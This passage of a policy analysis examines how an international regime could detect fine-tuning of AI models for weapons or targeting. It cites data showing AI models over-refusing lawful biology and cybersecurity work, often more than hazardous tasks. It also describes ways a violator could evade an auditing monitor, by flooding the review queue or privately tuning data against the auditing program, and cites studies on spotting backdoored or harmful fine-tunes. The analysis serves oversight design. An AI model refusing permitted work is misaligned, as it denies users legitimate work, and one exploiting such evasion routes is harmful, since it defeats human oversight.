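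### Lost safeguards and military purpose

The study tested whether fine-tuning had removed a model's safeguards, not whether the model was for military use. The agent had instructions to consider whether the model still refused harmful requests and whether its answers could do real damage. A model that finds tanks in aerial photographs has no refusals for fine-tuning to remove, and a military assistant could keep all its original safeguards and still violate a ban on military use.

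Detection rates might well be higher for fine-tuning with a military purpose. The eight harmful datasets were hard cases, whereas an agent that read EdgeRunner's training data should easily recognise the military doctrine in it. It should also easily recognise a file of labelled tank images, if the customer made no attempt to hide what they were.

The false-positive rate could easily be higher in practice, because the harmless set contained almost no datasets that resemble harmful ones. It had one biological dataset and no aerial or satellite images. Even a careful agent might not be able to tell a coastguard's ship photographs from a navy's, and nobody seems to have published a test of an auditing agent that looks for military purpose. The study also covered only supervised fine-tuning, so it provides no evidence on how well an agent would judge the grader in a reinforcement learning run.

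### Newer methods

Research in 2026 has moved towards examining models' internal activity. *CANARY* (2026) describes a method that looks there for signs of harmful fine-tuning, without asking the model to generate text. In one experiment, the researchers fine-tuned a model on harmful medical advice, on a harmless legal persona and on random text. The two harmless versions produced no signal. This is encouraging, but the experiment covered only two kinds of harmless training.

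*Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) tests a cheaper approach, in which a language model reviews a one-page summary of how fine-tuning changed the weights and makes a single judgement. The reviewer missed 7 corrupted updates and flagged 12 clean ones. Seven of the 12 were plain clean updates, and the reviewer flagged five of those again under different instructions. The mistakes therefore came more from the updates themselves than from chance, so pooling repeated reviews would not have removed most of them. A simple word-based rule also flagged eight of the 12, so using it as a second opinion would have cleared only four.

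### Error rates on lawful research

No one has published a false-positive rate for a filter that detects weapons-related training data. The closest evidence comes from classifiers that AI companies use to stop chatbots from helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks. These classifiers screen users' requests rather than training files, but lawful work that looks dangerous is hard for both to classify.

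*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, reports that these classifiers have a refusal rate of 0.05% on everyday traffic. At that rate, 10 million lawful runs would produce 5,000 false flags. Anthropic keeps the extra computation to about 1% by running a lightweight check first.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 combinations of AI model and agent software on 61 lawful biology tasks adapted from published research and 46 invented tasks that concealed a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74% on the lawful tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Nearly every combination refused lawful tasks more often than hazardous ones. For those combinations, a refusal had a likelihood ratio below 1, meaning it was evidence that the task was lawful.

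The tasks were designed to be difficult. The lawful ones often contained words such as "pathogen", and the hazards became clear only on close analysis. Most refusals came from company filters that block a request before the model can reason about it. For GPT-5.5, the filter blocked 40% of the lawful tasks and the model refused 4%. An agent that reads the material carefully might therefore make fewer errors than a filter, but the filters blocked too many tasks for the experiment to test this properly.

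To test how the subject of a request affects refusals, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, wrote each protein-design request in three versions, which differed mainly in whether the target was an ordinary human protein, a protein from a serious pathogen, or something like a controlled toxin. They counted refusals of the human-protein version as false positives. Overall refusal rates for the 19 models ranged from 0.1% to 94.6% on identical requests. Grok 4.20 was the best at telling the versions apart. It refused the most dangerous version 79 percentage points more often than the harmless one, though it ranked seventh for refusals overall. Claude Opus 4.7 was much worse than its predecessors at telling the versions apart, and no better at refusing the dangerous ones.

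Some of these errors are deliberate. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that blocked almost all biology requests and passed them to a less capable model. The Hacker News (2026) reported that these fallbacks occurred in under 5% of sessions at launch, counting all subjects and including justified blocks. But *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) found that the model refused 17.4% of questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam and 99.4% of rare-disease cases. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that retraining the classifier later cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. The retrained classifier still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, which include many of the lawful fine-tuning runs that would be hardest for a weapons monitor to clear.

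Some evidence suggests that a strict classifier need not raise many false alarms. *BioTIER* (2026) compares 52 models and concludes that a model can refuse more high-risk requests without refusing more ordinary biology. *BioFirewall* (2026) describes a system that screens research plans and reports that it refused none of 288 lawful ones. However, the upper bound on its false-alarm rate is 1.03%, and the plans were variations on fixed templates.

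Suppose a filter wrongly flags 7% of the estimated 180,000 lawful runs in biology and chemistry, the lowest rate that Wintermute and colleagues found, and 0.05% of all other lawful runs. It would raise 12,600 false flags in biology and chemistry and about 4,900 everywhere else. At the highest rate they found, 74%, it would raise 133,000 in biology and chemistry, more than the auditing agent would raise across all 10 million runs.

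Models also refuse legitimate requests in cybersecurity. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 requests from students defending computer networks in an official competition. Three models from 2024 refused 12.2% of them, including 43.8% of those about making systems harder to attack. The models refused more often when a request mentioned the student's authorisation (21.8%, compared with 11.6% for the others), perhaps because they had learned to treat such claims as a trick.

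Reviewers often need to know whether a customer is authorised to do the work. In its description of Fable 5's safeguards, Anthropic says that lawful and harmful high-risk security work differ in who is doing it and with what authority. A classifier can't establish either from the text alone. A verified customer record can at least show who the customer is, and it is much harder to fake than a claim in a prompt.

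### Inspection inside a sealed environment

Many companies would object less to an audit if no person saw their data. The audit could run inside a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a computer that hides its contents even from the machine's operator and can prove to outsiders which program it is running. The two sides would first agree on an auditing program. The customer would then send in the encrypted training file and model, and the program would examine them and release only an agreed result.

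That result could be a risk score, or confirmation that the base model and training file match what the customer declared. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes a related system, built into data-centre hardware, that could confirm a training run met agreed requirements without revealing the run's technical details or exact test results.

Scher and Thiergart consider secure testing of this kind nearly solved in theory for basic evaluations, but warn that existing hardware may not be secure enough for use between rival states. A government that owns the machine can take it apart in its own laboratory. Running the tests in a data centre that both sides trust would avoid this, but proving that the right model was delivered there would be hard. Baker and colleagues say only that such technology "may be highly applicable" to international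 agreements. The technology is closer to ready for a company checking its own customers than for a treaty.

An auditing agent also needs a capable AI model inside the sealed environment, and both sides would have to trust it. China might not accept an American company's model to judge Chinese training data. Both sides could examine an open-weight model such as Qwen 2.5, but in the study it was worse than Claude at exposing harmful fine-tunes. Egler and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 partly because the safeguards on the stronger Claude Opus 4 blocked it from working with material on chemical and biological weapons. A monitor would probably need special access to a version without those safeguards.

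Keeping an audit's findings secret also makes them less useful. A written report would help a reviewer understand a flag, but it might quote the customer's data, as the agent's reports did in the study. A score alone would reveal almost nothing about the data, but it would give an innocent customer no specific claim to answer. At the study's error rates, a sealed audit would clear about 9.9 million lawful runs without anyone reading their data. The owners of the other 100,000 would have to show their data to a reviewer or remain flagged.

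## Organising the review of flagged runs

An audit of all 10 million runs in the illustrative case would wrongly flag about 100,000 lawful runs, which people would then have to clear. They would have far less to do if the monitor first used records to choose which runs to audit, and people examined only the runs that the audit flagged.

### A review in three stages

Stage 1 uses only records, such as the base model, the customer's identity and the declared purpose. Suppose it keeps 5% of all runs but 90% of the prohibited ones. That leaves 500,000 runs, 90 of them prohibited, so the base rate rises from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 5,600. That performance may be achievable for a ban on biological and chemical weapons, since keeping every run that starts from a biological or chemical base model might do slightly better. The same assumption is optimistic for a targeting ban, because it is hard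 to tell from an object detector's base model what it will detect.

In stage 2, an AI agent audits the training data and the finished model. If it matches the rates in the study of auditing agents, 56% detection and 1% false positives, it would flag 50 of the 90 prohibited runs and about 5,000 lawful ones. Stage 2 would cost $5.5 million even at $11 a run, the price of ten pooled audits, compared with $110 million for auditing every run.

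In stage 3, a person spends eight hours on each flagged run, reading the agent's report, looking through the data and questioning the customer. Reviewing the 5,050 flagged runs takes about 40,000 hours a year, or 24 full-time reviewers. The record checks in stage 1 are well worth having, because without them the monitor would need about 470 reviewers, who would receive only six more prohibited runs.

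Even so, only about 1% of the runs that reach a person are prohibited, and the review has already missed half of the prohibited runs (10 at stage 1 and 40 at stage 2). The reviewers also have to be extremely accurate. If they recognise 90% of the prohibited runs they see and judge 1% of the lawful ones to be prohibited, they will accuse 45 violators and 50 innocent users. For nine accusations in ten to be right, they can misjudge only 5 of the 5,000 lawful runs, or 0.1%.

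### Staffing the human review

Twenty-four reviewers could handle only about 50 more flags a year than they expect to receive, so if a software update caused 200 extra flags, the backlog would take four years to clear. Thirty reviewers would clear it in about eight weeks. The reviewers would also need to cover drones, satellite imagery, virology and toxicology, in several languages, and those with spare time couldn't always help with a backlog in another field. A virologist, for example, couldn't take over the review of ship photographs.

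The work would be monotonous. Each of the 24 reviewers would see about 210 flags a year, of which two would be real. Someone who has cleared a hundred harmless runs in a row may well clear the next one too quickly. A manager could guard against this by adding some known weapons-oriented runs to the queue and checking whether the reviewers catch them.

The eight-hour figure also applies only if reviewers can work at a desk. Visiting sites takes much longer. In 2024 the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects industry under the Chemical Weapons Convention, used 1,141 inspector days on 137 ordinary chemical plants, or just over eight inspector days each (OPCW, 2025). If every flagged run needed a visit on that scale, the 5,050 flags would take 42,000 inspector days, about twelve times the OPCW's total for that year.

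### A weaker first stage and overlapping errors

The table repeats the calculation with less favourable assumptions. In the "weak records" version, stage 1 keeps 20% of all runs and only 60% of the prohibited ones. That is a likelihood ratio of 3, the same as the earlier guess for selecting runs that use eight or more data-centre chips.

In the "overlapping errors" version, both stages tend to misclassify the same look-alikes. The audit's false-positive rate still averages 1% across all lawful runs, but it is 20% for the 100,000 look-alikes and 0.8% for the rest. Stage 1 keeps look-alikes as often as it keeps prohibited runs, so 90,000 of them are among the 500,000 runs that the agent audits. The agent wrongly flags 18,000 of those look-alikes and about 3,300 other runs.

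| Version | Runs audited | False flags | True flags | Reviewers | Flags for each true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 500,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 24 | 100 |
| Weak records | 2 million | 20,000 | 34 | 94 | 600 |
| Overlapping errors | 500,000 | 21,000 | 50 | 100 | 420 |
| Weak records and overlapping errors | 2 million | 28,000 | 34 | 130 | 820 |
| Original, hosted services only | 120,000 | 1,200 | 12 | 6 | 100 |

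Overlapping errors do about as much harm as weak records and are probably harder to avoid, because a good first stage is supposed to keep runs that resemble weapons work. The reviewers remain affordable in every version. A group of governments could easily employ 130 people, though each would find a prohibited run only about once every four years.

In the last row, the monitor has records only from hosted services, which host 24% of all runs and 24% of prohibited runs. The review then needs six people but finds only 12 of the 100 prohibited runs. It would find fewer if violators avoided those services.

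### Inspecting chemical plants

Several existing regimes search for rare violations among much lawful activity. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, governments declare "other chemical production facilities", which are ordinary plants that make organic chemicals and might be able to make weapons. The OPCW visits a few each year to check that the declarations are accurate and that the plants aren't making weapons.

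At the end of 2024, 4,441 such plants were open to inspection. OPCW inspected 137 of them that year and 130 in 2025, or about 3% a year, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). It picks them by weighted random selection. An algorithm scores each plant's relevance, and the highest-scoring third of each country's not-yet-inspected plants goes into a pool that supplies about 70% of all inspections. The weighting is fairly mild. OPCW's *Report on the Performance of the Revised Methodology* (2023) shows that the most relevant plants made up 22% of the total and 40% of the inspections planned for 2022, so each was about 2.4 times as likely to be picked as a less relevant plant. Within a pool, the score hardly affected a plant's chances.

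Inspectors recorded no uncertainties in the 200 industry inspections of 2024, which included plants handling more dangerous chemicals. They raised issues that needed further attention in 11 inspections, and in 108 they recommended that the country add information to its declarations. Routine inspections therefore mostly improve the declarations, which is useful because everything else in the regime depends on their accuracy. They also give a would-be violator some reason to worry, because a plant with a 3% chance of inspection each year has about a 26% chance of at least one visit in ten years.

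A fine-tuning regime could copy the method if it inspected organisations instead of runs. The list of 4,000 defence-linked organisations imagined earlier is about as long as OPCW's list of plants, and inspecting 3% of them would mean 120 visits a year, which is feasible. But if eight of the 4,000 were doing prohibited work, inspectors would make only about one visit every four years to the eight combined.

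The comparison fails mainly because a chemical plant is large, fixed and slow to change. Inspectors must give at least 120 hours' notice before visiting an ordinary plant, according to India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention. A plant operator would find it hard to remove every trace of a production line in that time, but a fine-tuner could delete a training file in seconds, or use the five days to complete another 360 twenty-minute runs on one chip.

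Inspecting declared sites also does little about undeclared ones. Syria joined the convention in 2013, and OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025) says that the country's former government kept trying to mislead inspectors about the extent of its secret programme. More than 100 locations may have been involved. OPCW learned about the programme through special missions, interviews, samples and documents, and it gained much better access after the government fell. Only a three-quarters majority of OPCW's Executive Council can block a challenge inspection under the convention, but no member has ever requested one.

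### Suspicious-activity reports

American banks and other financial businesses must report transactions they suspect involve crime. The Treasury's financial crime unit, FinCEN, received 4.8 million of these reports in the 2025 fiscal year, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). Banks, savings associations and credit unions file about half of all reports, and sent 2.19 million in calendar year 2025, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026).

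FinCEN doesn't count how many reports turn out to be right. The nearest figure is the 2,795 subjects of FBI investigations who were convicted and had links to reports under the bank secrecy law. That is one conviction for every 1,700 suspicious-activity reports, but this ratio doesn't measure the reports' precision. Other agencies also win convictions, a conviction can come years after a report, and a single case can involve hundreds of reports. Some of the 2,795 may have had links only to routine reports of large cash transactions.

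Businesses have an incentive to report too much. FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in penalties in fiscal year 2025 for violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, while a bank that files an unnecessary report loses little more than staff time. The incentive would be even stronger for companies that host fine-tuning. Suppose every prohibited run that a host fails to report is eventually discovered and brings a $10 million penalty, while filing a report costs $50. In the illustrative case, the average run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being prohibited, so leaving it unreported carries an expected penalty of $100. The host would save money by reporting every run without reviewing any.

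A regulator could avoid this by setting the selection rule and punishing hosts only for failing to apply it. It could also charge hosts for each report that a reviewer clears, though they might then not report real suspicions.

Investigators nevertheless find the financial reports valuable, mostly as an archive to search. Only 11.7% of the investigations that the tax authority's criminal division opened in the 2025 fiscal year began with a bank-secrecy filing, but 88.6% of all those investigations had at least one filing about the main suspect. Government users searched the data nearly 64 million times. Records of who fine-tuned which base model could likewise be much more useful for following up a lead than for raising alarms, for example if a whistleblower names a laboratory or soldiers recover a drone with an unfamiliar targeting model.

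This comparison has its own weaknesses. Crimes such as fraud have victims who complain to the police, so investigators often have a name to search for, whereas nobody is likely to complain about a secret fine-tune. Moving money also usually requires a bank or another financial business, but fine-tuning doesn't require a hosted service.

### Listening for nuclear tests

Among these regimes, the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the best selector. The treaty is not yet in force, but CTBTO, the organisation preparing for it, already runs a worldwide network of stations to detect explosions. CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports 293 certified stations out of a planned 321. They record ground vibrations, underwater sound and low-frequency sound in the air, and some collect radioactive particles and gases.

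Analysts have to pick out nuclear tests from tens of thousands of detectable earthquakes a year, as well as explosions at mines and quarries. An explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, while in an earthquake two blocks of rock slide past each other, so the two produce different mixtures of waves, which helps analysts tell them apart. Analysts can also discard any event that began more than about ten kilometres down, because nobody can place a bomb that deep. A large chemical explosion can look like a small nuclear one on a seismometer, but it doesn't release radioactive xenon, so gas detectors can distinguish the two if enough gas escapes.

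The network detected all six tests that North Korea has declared, according to CTBTO (2026). It can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3% of the Hiroshima bomb's yield.

Below that size, the network has the same problem as other selectors. In February 2026 an American official said that China had carried out a nuclear test with a magnitude of about 2.75 on 22 June 2020 (Arms Control Association, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). The network had recorded two very small events, twelve seconds apart, at the time of the alleged test. They were far below the 500-tonne level, so CTBTO (2026) said it could not confidently assess their cause from this data alone. The treaty provides other ways to settle such disputes, including on-site inspections, but nobody can use them until nine more countries ratify the treaty and it enters into force.

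No comparable signal identifies prohibited fine-tuning. Power draw can separate training from inference about as well as seismic waves separate explosions from earthquakes. But the nuclear treaty bans every nuclear explosion, so anyone who detects one doesn't need to establish its purpose. By contrast, 10 million fine-tuning runs a year are lawful, and the prohibited ones look the same from outside.

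### Where to set the threshold

An audit gives each run a score, and the designer has to choose the score at which a person reviews the run. A lower threshold catches more prohibited runs, but each extra one can take far more reviewer time. In the study of auditing agents, allowing 5% false positives instead of 1% raised detection only from 56% to 60%. Among the 500,000 runs that pass stage 1, that change would catch three or four more prohibited runs and add 20,000 false flags. Reviewers would spend about 46,000 hours for each additional prohibited run caught, compared with about 800 hours for each of the 50 caught at the 1% rate.

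Reviewers could instead fix their workload by taking the 5,000 highest-scoring runs each year, whatever their scores. The OPCW effectively does this, since its members approve a budget for a set number of inspections. With a fixed quota, nobody has to prove the false-positive rate in advance, and the number of false alarms can never exceed what the staff can handle.

However, a violator could push its own run out of the top 5,000 by flooding the queue. It might use an AI agent to launch 10,000 harmless runs on data full of military vocabulary, which would cost about $13,000 at $1.30 a run. Limiting how many places any one organisation can take would make this harder, unless the violator could open hundreds of accounts under different names.

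Violators could also test their training data before submitting it. If they can get the auditing program, they can run it privately and edit the data until the score falls below the threshold. A company that checks its own customers can keep its program secret, but two rival states would both have to approve the program, so a state planning a violation would know exactly how its data would be checked.

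### Measuring what the review misses

The flags don't show how many prohibited runs the review missed. Auditing unflagged runs at random is an inefficient way to find out, because violations are so rare. In the illustrative case, about 50 prohibited runs remain among almost 10 million unflagged ones, or 1 in 200,000. At eight hours each, examining 200,000 runs to find one prohibited run would occupy 940 reviewers for a year.

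A smaller sample would give very little reassurance. Reviewing 5,000 unflagged runs would double the reviewers' work, and if they found no violations, the rule of three would only rule out more than about 6,000 missed ones. Sampling from the 495,000 runs that passed stage 1 and that the audit then cleared would be more efficient. About 40 of those runs are prohibited, but reviewing 5,000 of them would still have only a one-in-three chance of finding a prohibited one.

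The monitor could make some prohibited runs itself, which would be far cheaper. It could fine-tune 200 models for weapons work, submit them through ordinary accounts and count how many the review caught. If the review caught half, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate would be about 43% to 57%. The chip time would cost only a few hundred dollars, although preparing realistic data would cost much more. The agreement would have to authorise these tests, and testers should use harmless stand-ins for dangerous biological data. The result would apply only to the kinds of disguise that the testers thought of. A second team that doesn't know how the selector works would probably think of more.

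Random audits are still worth doing on a modest scale. They would show what lawful runs look like, which would help developers reduce false alarms. They would also give every run some chance of review, even if the violator had learned to avoid every selector. But at 5,000 audits a year, each run would have only a 1 in 2,000 chance of being audited, so the penalty would have to be enormous for random audits alone to deter anyone.

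### Deadlines and appeals for lawful users

About 99% of the flagged users in the original version have done nothing wrong, so the regime should normally let them keep working during the review. A hosted service could let the run finish and keep the resulting model on its own servers, where it can withdraw access later. It could allow the customer to download the weights once a reviewer has cleared the run. This would be less convenient for the customer, but they wouldn't have to wait a week for the results of a twenty-minute experiment.

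Each review should also have a deadline, perhaps five working days, after which the customer can download the model unless the reviewer gives a specific reason to hold it. With about 20 new flags each working day, reviewers would have around 100 open cases at a time. But automatic release gives a violator another reason to flood the queue. A longer hold would be reasonable for runs that might help with biological weapons, because one mistake could do much more harm.

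Evidence can also disappear during a delay. In August 2025 the OPCW learned of 75 undeclared cylinders at a Syrian military base that might count as chemical weapons. It asked the authorities to leave them in place and postponed its visit for safety reasons. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said someone had removed them a month earlier and they had reportedly ended up in a scrapyard. A hosted service should therefore save the training file, the grader and the model as soon as the audit flags a run, before it tells the customer.

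Companies that do look-alike work need more than a fast review, because the audit would flag them repeatedly. In the version with overlapping errors, 18,000 of the 21,000 false flags come from look-alikes, which might belong to about 2,000 organisations. Reviewers could spend two days on each organisation and then clear all its similar runs for a year. This would take 32,000 hours instead of 144,000 and reduce the staff from about 100 to 35. But a weapons project would be easy to hide in a cleared drone company, so reviewers would need to examine a few of its runs at random.

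A proper right of appeal would require few extra staff. If reviewers ruled against 50 lawful runs and 45 prohibited ones, and everyone appealed, an independent panel spending 40 hours on each case would need only two or three more people. Suppose the panel cleared 90% of the lawful users and 10% of the violators. The findings against five lawful users and about 40 violators would stand, raising the share of correct findings from 47% to 89%. Appeals would therefore protect innocent users and make the findings credible enough for a government to act on.

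The panel would have to judge each run from scratch, or it would repeat the reviewers' mistakes. It would also have to tell users why the reviewer ruled against their run, so a sealed audit must release more than a score at this stage. In an international agreement, the panel would need members whom both sides accept. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which would stop one state from using false alarms against a rival's companies. But a state could then protect its own violators by withholding approval.

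### Checking deployed systems instead

The regime could also check the systems in which people use the models, instead of monitoring training. A fine-tuning run may last twenty minutes, but an army that wants a targeting model will use it for years, on many drones and with many soldiers. A model's purpose is also much clearer once it is in use. A coastguard might train the same ship detector as a missile developer, but an inspector who finds the detector on a missile will know it is for targeting.

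There are also far fewer systems to check. Suppose the world's armies and arms companies have 2,000 types of drone, missile and targeting software, and ten of them (1 in 200) contain a prohibited model. A selector that catches 90% of the prohibited systems and wrongly flags 1% of the others would give 9 true flags and about 20 false ones. The 2,000 is a guess, but even if there were ten times as many types and still only ten with a prohibited model, about one flag in 23 would be true. Reviewers could examine all the flagged systems without looking at any civilian training files.

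States would have to let foreigners inspect some of their most secret weapons, which they might resist even more strongly than companies resist opening their data. The inspection might also prove little, because an army could load a permitted model before the inspectors arrived and replace it with the prohibited one after they left, without changing the hardware. Tamper-resistant hardware that runs only approved models would make this harder, but the army would have to agree to install it in its weapons.

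Scher and Thiergart consider monitoring deployed models critical to many policy goals but difficult, because a monitor would have to know about every copy. One approach they find promising is to use strong security to keep a model's weights inside one data centre and monitor that data centre closely. This could work for a company's most advanced model, but not for a derivative of an open-weight model, whose weights can already be on thousands of machines, or for a small detector that has to run on a drone when communications are cut.

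Checking deployment is least useful for biological and chemical weapons. A laboratory might use its fine-tuned model for one afternoon, save a list of promising sequences or molecules, and delete the model, leaving no deployed system for inspectors to find. They would have to look for a later physical step, such as an order to a company that makes DNA or a purchase of unusual chemicals.
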